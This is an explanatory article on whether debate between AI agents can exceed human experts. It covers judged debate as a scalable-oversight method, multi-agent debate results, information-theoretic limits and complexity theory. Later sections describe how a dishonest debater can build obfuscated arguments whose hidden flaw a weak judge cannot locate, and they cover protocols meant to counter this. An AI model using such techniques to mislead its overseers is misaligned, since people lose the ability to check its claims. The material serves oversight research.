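# Can Debate Between AI Agents Produce New Insights or Exceed Human Experts?

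## What would it mean for a debate to go beyond its debaters?

Debate between AI agents is a family of methods in which agents exchange arguments about a question before the answer is final. Each agent is a running copy of an AI model with its own instructions and memory, and sometimes with tools such as a search engine or a way to run code. Several agents often share the same underlying model. Researchers use debate to help a person or a weaker model judge answers that would be hard to check unaided, and to get better answers from the models themselves.

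People argue partly to reach conclusions that none of them started with. Whether AI agents can do the same depends on what counts as going beyond the participants. In published claims, this ranges from as little as a group scoring higher than one of its members to a mathematical or engineering result that no expert had reached.

### How the models learn, and why runs differ

The agents discussed here run on large language models. Training begins with a very large body of text, split into short pieces of words called tokens. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Later stages add human ratings and tasks with checkable answers. The training distribution is the range of text and tasks from which a model learned,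 treated as a probability distribution. The weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so a debate between finished models changes only the text that each agent reads before it writes.

To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with that token added. A different draw early in a solution can lead to a different method and a different result. The AI company Thinking Machines points out in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that some variation remains even when users set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Debate between copies of a model depends on this variation, because copies that always gave the same answer would have nothing to argue about.

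### Two traditions with one name

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes judged debate as a way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot evaluate directly. Two agents see a question and state opposing answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human or AI judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. That agent wins and the other loses. The agents train by self-play, meaning that a model improves by competing against copies of itself. The proposal depends on the assumption that, in these debates, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

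Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reports that language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so the three researchers relied on conceptual arguments and a toy experiment with images. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) later ran the protocol with language models in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Two debaters defended opposing answers, for three rounds by default, and the judges were mostly weaker models than the debaters.

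Multi-agent debate has a different aim. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023) uses it to try to make answers more accurate. The agents answer a question separately, then read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. A simple rule then combines the final answers. No agent has a side to defend, and no judge is needed.

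One of their problems shows the difference. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, and the task is to find the total number of gems. There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the total is 595. In the multi-agent exchange, one agent first answered 225 and another answered 595. Each then read the other's solution and answered again, and the final answer was 595.

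Suppose the same chest came up in a judged debate, with Alice defending 595 and Bob defending 225. Alice can point out that the diamonds and rubies alone come to 315, already more than Bob's total, without taking the judge through the whole calculation. If Bob disputes the number of rubies, the judge only has to decide whether 175 minus 35 is 140, which even a judge who could not have solved the original problem can do.

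The two methods also treat a change of mind in opposite ways. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about where to go on holiday, in which Alice proposes Alaska and Bob answers with Bali. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she should lose, even if Hawaii is the best of the three, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. This rule pushes agents to open with their best answer. Irving and colleagues note that after training, one can skip the argument and take the opening answer. So in judged debate, any answer that surpasses the judge has to come from an agent, and the argument serves to expose that answer's merits and flaws.

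In multi-agent debate, agents are meant to revise their answers, so the group can reach an answer that none of them started with. In another problem from Du and colleagues, Carla is downloading a 200-gigabyte file at 2 gigabytes a minute. At 40%, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and the download begins again from zero. She spends 40 minutes on the lost download, 20 on the restart and 100 on the full download, for a total of 160. Both agents started with wrong answers, and one reached 160 during the exchange. The group went beyond its opening answers in a small way, but we can't tell from the transcript whether a third agent working alone would also have found 160.

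### What to compare a debate with

The usual rival to multi-agent debate is the majority vote, which takes the most common answer among independent attempts that never saw each other. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, put the two methods into one notation. Let $y_{i,t}$ be agent $i$'s answer after round $t$, and let $V$ be the rule that returns the most frequent answer. Then

- a majority vote of $N$ agents returns $V(y_{1,0}, \dots, y_{N,0})$;
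- a debate of $T$ rounds returns $V(y_{1,T}, \dots, y_{N,T})$, where each $y_{i,t}$ depends on the question and on the answers that agent $i$ saw from round $t-1$.

A vote is therefore a debate with $T = 0$. Holding the opening answers fixed and comparing the two isolates what the exchange added.

It does not yet make the comparison fair, because the debate has used more test-time compute, the computing done while a model works on a problem rather than during training. Three agents that each answer in three rounds produce nine answers, and they could have made nine independent attempts instead. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, matched their debates with votes among the same number of independent answers. The two methods generated nearly the same amount of text, but debate still processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total because every agent had to reread its peers'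 answers in each round.

Letting a single agent work for longer sometimes takes less computation than running a debate. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), one agent running a Qwen model, with a longer allowance and a prompt to work carefully and check its work, scored 66.7% on a hard set of exam questions and used 619 tokens. Debate between agents running the same model scored 60.7% and used 17,401. The prompts differed in wording as well as length, so the gap is not purely an effect of debate. Still, a study that compared debate only with a model asked directly for its answer would have missed the single-agent option. As Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) complain in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, researchers often tested new debate methods with only that comparison.

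Voting works only when separate answers can match. Two computer programs or two proofs will rarely match word for word, so voting has to be replaced by a verifier, which is a check on an answer that does not depend on persuasion, such as a proof checker, a scoring program or an experiment. With a verifier, the natural baseline is best@k, the best result the verifier finds among $k$ independent attempts. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compares this baseline with team@k, the result of $k$ agents that communicate while they work. These agents share results and failures on a common task without taking opposing sides, so strictly speaking they do not debate. But the comparison tests the broader idea that agents can achieve more by communicating than by working separately.

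If $s$ out of $n$ solo runs succeeded, the chance that a random $k$ of them include at least one success is

$$\text{best@}k = 1 - \binom{n-s}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

On a puzzle game called FT09, 6 of 64 solo runs (9.4%) succeeded. The formula gives 25.9% for three independent agents. Teams of three that shared their findings solved the game in 90% of trials. More attempts account for the rise from 9.4% to 25.9%, so only the rise from 25.9% to 90% can be credited to communication.

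Comparisons must also track what the agents received from outside. In a closed exchange, as with the gems and the download, agents receive only each other's messages, while in an open exchange they can also consult sources, run code or do experiments. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) similarly distinguishes systems in which agents keep transforming each other's outputs from systems that bring the evidence back in. Park and colleagues' teams had open exchanges, because they could run programs and see scores. When an open exchange succeeds, the tools may be partly responsible.

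### Four claims that need separate evidence

A report that debate "works" may be making any of these claims:

1. The debate beats one agent.
2. The debate beats the same number of independent agents, or more strictly the same computing spent on independent attempts.
3. The result is new to the record, meaning that no human or AI source had stated it before.
4. The result is beyond what experts can do.

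Debate can beat a single agent and still do worse than a plain vote among several agents. Choi and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on seven sets of questions. One agent averaged 72.05% accuracy, and the best form of debate among five agents averaged 73.77%. A plain vote among five agents, which required no debate rounds, averaged 76.91%.

A team can beat independent agents and still produce nothing new. Park and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. On the game LP85, all 64 solo runs failed, while teams of five solved it in 65% of trials. This is strong evidence that communication helped. But the benchmark's reference scores come from people playing for the first time, so solving LP85 did not exceed human ability. The game was not out of reach for AI in general either, since Park and colleagues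 note that the newer GPT-6 Astra now easily does well on the benchmark.

The same researchers also set agents a packing problem, in which a program must fit irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. The score is the share of the rectangle that the pieces fill, averaged over 70 hidden cases. The best solo run scored 0.883, and a team of three reached 0.945. Computing was equal here, since 20 teams of three and 60 solo agents had three hours each. The team's score also beat the best published figure of 0.894, which four AI agents had set. The comparison included no human specialists, so it cannot support a claim about experts.

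The paper's best evidence for the fourth claim is a contest to shrink a program that recognises handwritten digits while keeping 99.4% accuracy. A team of four agents got it down to 1,957 bytes, while the best of four independent agents reached 3,160. The smallest known human solution takes 2,461 bytes, so the team beat the best published human result. It is less clear whether the team beat what experts *could* do, because the human figure comes from one developer's open-source model, which Park and colleagues rebuilt in their own format. A few specialists with a prize to win and 96 hours to work might do better than 2,461 bytes, and perhaps better than 1,957.

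Novelty alone is easy to produce. The product of two random fifty-digit numbers has almost certainly never appeared in print, and any computer can calculate it instantly.

### Finding an answer and recognising it

A method can fail because no agent produces the right answer, or because one does and the group submits something else. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of success as a product:

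$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{a correct candidate exists}) \times P(\text{it is selected} \mid \text{it exists}).$$

The two factors can behave very differently. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attempt competition-style mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. At least one attempt was correct on 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts, and on 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, majority votes and trained scoring models hardly improved at picking out the right answer, with the largest gain being from 40.50% to 41.41%. Some of the late successes may be lucky guesses, because the researchers checked only the final answers. Still, the model could produce correct answers to far more problems than those methods could identify.

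A flawed verifier also sets a limit that more attempts cannot lift. Suppose that each attempt at a problem is correct with probability $p$, that the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability $\tau$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, and that the system submits a random accepted answer. Iyengar shows that as attempts accumulate, success approaches

$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.1$, $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, the limit is one half. The verifier is right nine times in ten, but half of the answers it accepts are wrong because wrong answers are much more common than right ones.

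The agents with 225 and 595 gems had to recognize a right answer that was there from the start, while the agents working on Carla's download first had to find theirs. Judged debate addresses recognition. Irving and colleagues compare the gap between finding and recognizing an answer to the one in computer science between problems that are easy to solve and problems whose solutions are easy to check. They argue that debate can help a judge assess even answers too hard for the judge to check alone. In a closed multi-agent debate, the same agents must both find and recognize the answer, and their agreement replaces a check. A persuasive mistake can then displace a correct answer that the group already had.

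## Can argument give models knowledge they do not already hold?

If two copies of a model debate the same question, they have identical weights and neither has seen anything the other has not. A sceptic could accept that the debate may correct a slip in arithmetic but argue that it cannot teach the copies anything new, because every message comes from the same weights and the same question. A theorem in information theory formalises this objection. The theorem is sound, but it rules out less than it first appears to.

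### The data processing inequality

In the theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948, the entropy $H(W)$ of an unknown quantity $W$ measures in bits how uncertain it is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between $W$ and an observation $X$ is the average amount of uncertainty about $W$ that $X$ removes:

$$I(W;X) = H(W) - H(W \mid X).$$

Now suppose that someone produces $Y$ from $X$ alone, without another look at $W$. The three then form a Markov chain, $W \to X \to Y$, and the data processing inequality holds:

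$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;X).$$

However cleverly one processes $X$, the result cannot contain more information about $W$ than $X$ did.

If a friend in another room watches a coin toss and reports the result by phone, correctly nine times in ten, the report carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin. If the listener passes it on with the same reliability, the second report is correct 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. Ten people who had heard only the first report could not learn more than 0.53 bits about the coin by discussing it, however long they talked.

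*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the inequality to teams of agents. Let $C$ be the full context available to a single agent, $M$ the messages that a team writes from that context, and $Y$ the correct answer. Then $I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$. An ideal single agent could also write the team's messages itself and apply the team's rule for choosing an answer, so its lowest achievable error rate cannot be higher than the team's.

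### A ceiling on closed debate

Shin extends the argument to successive rounds of debate. Let $E$ be the evidence that comes with a claim, and let $O^t$ be the outputs of all the agents together after round $t$. The theorem has four conditions: the agents share the same weights, they receive the evidence only once, each round depends only on the previous round's outputs and the weights, and the protocol treats the agents' outputs symmetrically. Under these conditions the debate is a Markov chain, $E \to O^0 \to O^1 \to \cdots$, and so

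$$I(E;O^{t+1}) \le I(E;O^t).$$

If the evidence is a clinical trial that enrolled only men, and no opening answer mentions this, models in later rounds cannot get that fact from the messages.

A round that merges different sets of outputs into one, as a vote or a summary does, can lose information about the evidence. Shin also claims that such a merge always loses information, but a summary that drops only the greetings loses nothing about the evidence. A vote usually loses a great deal, because a choice among $K$ verdicts can carry at most $\log_2 K$ bits, which is one bit for a yes or a no, however long the evidence was.

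To look for the effect in practice, Shin ran 16 methods, mainly with GPT-4o, on 300 claims from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with evidence from research abstracts. Shin scored each response by how far the evidence supported it. A model split the response into separate claims, and software compared each one with every passage of evidence. A claim earned credit only if a passage entailed it, and earned more if the two were also close in meaning. The response's score was the average over its claims.

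| Method | Accuracy | Evidence-support score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, direct answer | 0.588 | 0.349 |
| One agent with document retrieval | 0.481 | 0.301 |
| DebateCV, a form of debate | 0.517 | 0.200 |
| Debate with document retrieval | 0.494 | 0.204 |
| Debate reduced to a majority vote | 0.536 | 0.006 |
| Socratic questioning, closed | 0.353 | 0.308 |
| Socratic questioning, open | 0.482 | 0.343 |

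DebateCV kept 88% of the direct answer's accuracy, but its evidence-support score fell by 43%. Shin calls this pattern the Debate Trap, in which verdicts stay fairly accurate while the reasoning behind them becomes less grounded in the evidence. Measuring only accuracy would show a drop of seven percentage points but miss most of the damage. The majority vote scored near zero on evidence support mostly because its output was a verdict of about thirty characters, with no reasoning to check.

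A separate theorem applies to the open method in the last row. Information about the evidence cannot fall if each round keeps everything from the previous round and adds material produced with direct access to the evidence, so that $O^{t+1} = (O^t, A^{t+1})$. In Shin's version, one role drafts the reasoning, another asks questions about its weak points, and a checker goes back to the evidence to answer them. This restored 98% of the direct answer's evidence-support score but did not restore accuracy, which was lower than in DebateCV.

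The table also fits the theorem less well than Shin suggests. Closed Socratic questioning scored 0.308, only 0.035 below the open version. DebateCV scored 0.200, which is 0.108 below closed questioning. The theorem cannot explain this gap, which is three times as large, because both methods are closed. Adding document retrieval to debate brought its score to only 0.204. How the agents talked to each other seems to have mattered more than whether they received new evidence.

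Another difficulty is that the evidence-support score does not estimate mutual information, as Shin acknowledges. In one form of debate, it fell from 0.156 in the first round to 0.125 in the fourth, then rose to 0.131 in the fifth. The score also counts only support from a single passage. It therefore gives no credit for conclusions that follow from two passages together but from neither alone, which are the kind one might hope for from a debate. On a measure of whether individual claims were true, regardless of support from the supplied passages, one form of debate scored 0.59 and the direct answer 0.32.

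Shin repeated the experiment on 1,000 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking collection drawn from Wikipedia. The majority-vote debate again scored almost zero. Debate with its reasoning intact showed a real but very small loss of support, 0.09 standard deviations compared with 1.12 on SciFact. The open method wrote its own evidence in this experiment, so the result could not confirm that outside evidence restores the lost support. The human ratings were also inconclusive because the raters agreed barely more often than chance.

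### Agents usually see the question again

The theorem requires that the agents receive the evidence once and then work only from each other's outputs. Common debate prompts, however, repeat the question. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes a standard procedure in which each agent receives the question again in every later round, along with the earlier responses. The prompt in *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (2025) opens each round by returning to the original question. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) puts the full problem text at the top of each debate turn, and the template that *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) takes from Choi and colleagues ends with the question.

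In a mathematics problem, the question contains all the evidence. An agent that overlooked the words "twice as many" in the first round of the gem puzzle can read them in the second, even if no other agent mentioned them. $O^{t+1}$ then depends on the question as well as on $O^t$, so the inequality between rounds no longer follows. Shin accepts this and says the theorem does not apply to debates that show the evidence in every round. The theorem still covers an exchange in which agents read a long report once and then work from each other's summaries.

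A weaker ceiling survives the change of prompt. Let $Z$ stand for everything the agents start with: their weights, the question and any documents. If nothing else comes in, then for any fact $W$ about the world,

$$I(W;O^t) \le I(W;Z) \quad \text{for every round } t.$$

This allows the messages to become more informative as the debate continues. For example, an agent may recall in the third round something that was in the weights all along but that no agent had mentioned. But the agents cannot go beyond the information in $Z$. Random sampling does not help, because the random draws are independent of $W$.

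If a sealed envelope contains a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 and a thousand agents each name a different number in that range, one of them must be right. The agents cannot work out which one by discussion, so the group has produced the correct answer without learning what it is.

### Information without the work of extracting it

The inequality compares ideal observers. Tran and Kiela define the lowest achievable error as the minimum over every possible way of getting from context to answer, including ways that no computer could finish in time. Real models have higher error than this, so an exchange could still help them.

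Their own results show some of that room. They gave a single agent and several kinds of team the same limit on reasoning tokens and tested them on questions that require linking several facts. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 42.7% and debate 42.0%, which fits the theory. But for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. Gemini tended to stop reasoning well before the limit when it had only one turn, and a prompt to analyse the question first raised the single agent to 45.5%. So most of debate's lead there probably came from getting the model to reason more.

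Tran and Kiela also replaced some of the context's tokens with random ones. With 30% replaced, a single Qwen agent still did better than a team that split the problem into steps, but at 70% the team was clearly ahead. The team made better use of the remaining context, though it had no more information than the single agent.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) separates the effect of information from that of computation more cleanly. In one task, an agent receives a complete table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries in a compressed code and must report one of them. The agent found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases with an allowance of 4,096 reasoning tokens, and in all 25 with 32,768. The table and the prompt were the same both times, so the three errors came from too little computation, although 25 cases is a small sample.

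Mathematics is a larger-scale example. The axioms and rules of a formal system determine what one can prove in it, so by Shannon's measure, any theorem, deep or trivial, adds zero bits once the axioms are known. Yet mathematicians do not know the theorem until somebody finds a proof.

### A number and its factors

Take the number 8,633, and suppose that it is the product of two different primes below 100. There are 25 such primes and therefore 300 possible pairs. If all pairs are equally likely, it takes $\log_2 300 \approx 8.2$ bits to specify one. Every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the product $N$ settles which primes $P$ and $Q$ produced it:

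$$H(P,Q \mid N) = 0.$$

By Shannon's measure, anyone who has seen the number 8,633 already has all 8.2 bits of information about its factors, but most people who see it still don't know what the factors are.

Two agents could find the factors of 8,633 in a closed exchange. The first proposes dividing by each prime in turn, which works but needs 24 divisions. The second points out that $a^2 - b^2 = (a-b)(a+b)$ and suggests looking for two squares whose difference is 8,633. The smallest square above 8,633 is $93^2 = 8{,}649$, which is larger by 16, or $4^2$. The factors are therefore $93 - 4 = 89$ and $93 + 4 = 97$. The first agent multiplies them and gets 8,633.

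Neither agent had stated the factors at the start, and neither received outside information. The data processing inequality still holds because the number already contained the information about its factors, though the agents had to compute them. One agent could have done all of this alone, so the example shows only that a closed exchange can reach an unknown answer and gives no reason to prefer an exchange. Multiplying two primes of several hundred digits each is still easy, but finding them by dividing their product by every candidate would take longer than any computer could run.

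### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, try to measure what Shannon's theory leaves out. They start from an observer with limited computing time. Suppose that the observer wants to describe some data $X$ using a program $P$ that assigns probabilities to possible data and runs within a time limit $T$. The full description consists of the program and whatever the program fails to predict. The best program is the one that makes the total shortest:

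$$P^* = \arg\min_P \big\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)] \,\big\}.$$

The length of this best program, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity of the data. It measures the structure that an observer with that much time can extract. The second term, the time-bounded entropy, measures the part that still looks random. A repeating string such as 010101 has little of either. A page of random digits has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can assign every digit the same probability. A large body of ordinary text has a lot of both.

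Under these definitions, computation can create information. The simplest proof uses pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can tell from a truly random one. Their existence is a standard assumption in cryptography. The output's Shannon entropy cannot exceed the seed's, but its time-bounded entropy is higher by nearly the difference in length. Finzi and colleagues also give the example of a sequence made of two primes and their product. Completing it is easy when the primes come first and hard when the product comes first, although the total Shannon entropy is the same in either order.

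So far the gain is only in apparent randomness, which is not knowledge. To show that computation can also create structure, Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell turns on or off according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. They started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Since the first row and the rule determine the final row, it contains no new information by Shannon's measure. But how well the models learned depended on the rule. They quickly learned to predict the output of rule 15, which produces a regular pattern, and made no progress on rule 30, whose output looked like noise. On rule 54 they kept improving throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

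A model can even learn methods that the process behind its data never used. In another experiment, a program generated sequences of symbols from a table of probabilities, and the model received only part of the table. The model learned to estimate the hidden part from the sequence, although the program never estimated anything. Finzi and colleagues illustrate the idea with AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's remark about murder mysteries. An author can choose the culprit first and plant the clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the culprit's name has to solve the case. A model that learns from human text may therefore have to learn skills that the writers did not use when writing it.

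This counters the claim that a closed process can never yield anything worth learning, as does AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess without any human games. Neither shows that argument between language models also yields something worth learning. Epiplexity measures what a model could absorb from data during training, but a debate between finished models leaves their weights unchanged. Finzi and colleagues also stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure is useful for a particular task. And rule 30 shows that a great deal of computation can produce something that looks like noise.

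### Putting separate facts together

Agents can also reach something new by combining what each of them knows. Chu and Shen describe an order for a product with one of two connector types. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent on its own can only give a 50% chance that the order was correct. Let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be what the two agents know, and let $Y$ be whether the types match. Then

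$$I(Y;U_1) = I(Y;U_2) = 0, \qquad I(Y;U_1,U_2) = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

One message settles a question that neither agent had any information about. This is consistent with Shin's theorem, which limits the group's combined outputs but still allows each agent to learn from the others.

The final answer depends on what the agents send each other as well as on what they know. Chu and Shen tested 60 orders that also specified capacity and temperature. The final answer was right in all 60 cases when the agents passed on the specifications, but in only 44 when they passed on just their probabilities. Both Qwen models had calculated their probabilities exactly, so the errors came from the format of the messages. Voting has the same weakness, since two answers of "50%" can't be combined into a better one.

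Agents can sometimes learn from each other by sharing only their probabilities. Suppose a machine is in one of two equally likely states, and three agents each read a different sensor that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. If all three readings agree, the odds are $(7/3)^3$, or about 12.7 to 1, and the group can be 93% confident. But if all three agents read the same sensor, their agreement adds nothing, and the group should still be only 70% confident. Copies of one model with the same prompt are much closer to agents sharing a sensor, because they may recall different things but have no separate evidence about the world. Agents are more likely to have different information to combine if they are given different documents or are models with different training.

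Dividing up the material can also save work. In the 1,024-entry table task, Chu and Shen let one agent ask for the entry it needed, and the agent holding the table sent only that entry. This gave 25 correct answers out of 25 within the smaller reasoning allowance. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) proves that communication helps with some long tasks and derives limits on how many agents and how much communication those tasks require.

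### New consequences and new facts

A closed exchange can therefore derive new consequences, such as a proof, a counterexample, a faster algorithm, a contradiction between two published claims, or a link between results from fields whose specialists do not read each other's work. Such a result can be new to the record even though it adds no Shannon information to what the agents held, because no real reasoner immediately sees everything that follows from the material it has.

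A new fact about the world is one that the agents' starting material does not determine, such as which connector is in the box, whether a drug lowers blood pressure in a group that nobody has studied, or what happened yesterday. Agents in a closed exchange can propose a hypothesis, work out its consequences and design an experiment to test it, but somebody has to run the experiment to learn the outcome. In the games that Park and colleagues used, for example, discussion before the first move could at best have improved the agents' guesses about the rules.

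How much agents can learn through argument depends partly on their computing power. The shape of a molecule may follow from known physics but be far easier to measure than to calculate. An agent without enough computing time has to get such a result from outside, just as it would a new fact.

For the same reason, opening an exchange to outside sources and tools can help in two ways. A laboratory measurement or a current document brings in facts that the agents did not have. Running a deterministic program whose code and input they already hold gives them a consequence that they might have got wrong by reasoning in text, or never reached. It adds no new facts about the world, because the code and input already determine the output. A proof checker similarly confirms that each step of an argument follows from the ones before.

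The agents can get that confirmation for 8,633 from a single multiplication, but every copy of the model may miss the same faulty step in a long prose argument.

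## Can a judge recognise an answer beyond the judge's own ability?

Someone who cannot find the factors of 8,633 can still check them by multiplying 89 by 97. Expert answers rarely come with such a short check, and a patient who reads two long arguments about a treatment may be unable to tell which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed judged debate for cases like this. Their 2018 paper includes a theorem about how far two debaters can extend what a weak judge can check.

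### One adviser or two

The theorem belongs to complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. It replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. This means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. By contrast, trying every combination of $n$ yes-or-no choices takes $2^n$ steps, which is about a million for 20 choices and a billion for 30.

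Without help, a judge of this kind can decide the problems in the class P. An adviser who supplies a proof extends this to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check. Suppose the question is whether 8,633 has a factor between 2 and 90. The adviser says 89, and the judge confirms it with one division. A dishonest adviser can't make the judge accept a false claim, because no false proof passes the check. But if no proof arrives, the judge can't tell whether the answer is "no" or the adviser is withholding a proof.

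When Bob can reply to Alice, her claim has to survive every possible reply, because he needs only one that defeats it. If they alternate for a polynomial number of turns and both play perfectly, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. In the table, $q$ is the question, $H$ is the judge's yes-or-no decision, $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every".

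| Help available to the judge | What the judge can decide | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | $H(q)$ | P |
| One adviser's proof | $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ | NP |
| One claim and one reply | $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P |
| Many alternating turns | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)$ | PSPACE |

PSPACE includes perfect play in the board game Go, if the number of moves is limited. A novice cannot assess an opening move that AlphaZero proposes. But if two copies of AlphaZero play the game to its end, the novice only has to check that the moves are legal and count the score. Computer scientists believe that P, NP and PSPACE are all different, although nobody has proved even that P and NP differ.

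With a single adviser, a judge can verify answers to problems beyond NP if the judge can ask random follow-up questions. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time judge can then verify any computation in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that such methods need a task with a precise mathematical definition. The general theorem fails when some steps depend on a black box, such as a person's opinion of whether a contract clause is clear. Competition between two debaters avoids this problem, which is one reason to use a second debater.

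### From 1,024 entries to one

Suppose a ledger has 1,024 entries that add up to 51,200, and Alice claims the total is 51,210. Bob disputes this. Alice must give a total for each half of the ledger, and the judge checks that her two figures add up to 51,210. The true halves add up to 51,200, so at least one of her figures is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half in two, and they repeat the process.

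The disputed part shrinks from 1,024 entries to 512, then to 256, and after ten halvings only one entry is left. The judge looks it up and finds that Alice has misstated it. If Alice had told the truth throughout, Bob would have had no false figure to point to, and the last entry would have matched her claim.

The judge has done ten additions and read one entry, while adding up the whole ledger would have taken 1,023 additions. The difference grows quickly with the size of the ledger, since 20 halvings are enough for more than a million entries. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to settle how many primes are below a very large number. The debaters halve the range until their disagreement is narrowed to one number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime.

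Bob could pick out the wrong half only because he already knew the correct totals. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, so they can find the answer before the debate begins. It is about whether a judge can recognise the answer and doesn't explain how anyone discovers it.

The judge also needs evidence at the end of the debate that neither debater can fake, such as the ledger itself. Irving and colleagues note that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. They also say their complexity results are only analogies, and they do not expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

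### Debaters with limited computing power

In the original protocol, an honest debater might need an exponential number of steps to answer a liar. This is a serious gap because real debaters have limited computing power, so the protocol may favour lies in practice.

Doubly-efficient debate, the subject of the 2023 paper, removes that requirement for some problems. The honest debater can always win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge also does little work, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage matters, but experts cannot read a whole contract for each training example. With debate, a person needs to read only a small,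 fixed number of sentences from each contract.

For this to work, the debaters must be able to write out the complete reasoning in steps that people could check if they had enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model may reach a conclusion in a few steps that make sense to another model, while the version a person could judge is too long for any AI system to write. An expert who recognises a disease at a glance would face a similar problem if asked to derive the diagnosis from principles that a layperson accepts.

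Debaters could write out only the part under dispute, as Alice did with the ledger, but this gives a liar a way to avoid being caught.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Suppose Alice claims that a thousand-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two primes of similar size. A fast test can show that a number has factors without finding them, so both debaters know her claim is false. Alice divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into ten ranges. For each range, she makes a separate claim that it contains no factor.

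Exactly one of the ten claims is false. Bob would have to find a factor to identify it, and no known method could do that in a reasonable time. If he guesses, he will probably challenge a true claim, and even if he guesses right, Alice can split that range into ten smaller ones. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, meaning one with a flaw that neither side can locate, even though both may know it exists.

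The same thing happened in debates between people. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran experiments in 2020, mostly with simple but counterintuitive physics questions, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Debaters defending the wrong answer built long chains of argument that their opponents could not rebut briefly. A judge cannot simply distrust long arguments, because the honest explanation may be long too.

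In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for them instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then chooses a subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she is right, she scores more points the further off he was. At the last level, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

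In the prime example, Bob has no idea which of the ten claims is false, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Suppose that Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, and that somebody then checks the claim. If it is true, she gains 0.1, and if it is false, she loses 0.9. Since she doesn't know where the flaw is either, her average gain is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Alice can gain only by knowing something that Bob's probabilities miss, so she gains nothing by hiding a flaw from both Bob and herself. An honest Alice does better, because she can gain by pointing out claims that she knows to be true but Bob rates as unlikely. The stakes also rise with each level of splitting, so although Alice may lose to Bob's bad estimates for a while, she wins back more than she lost once he gives an accurate one or a person decides.

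### Arguments that can survive small errors

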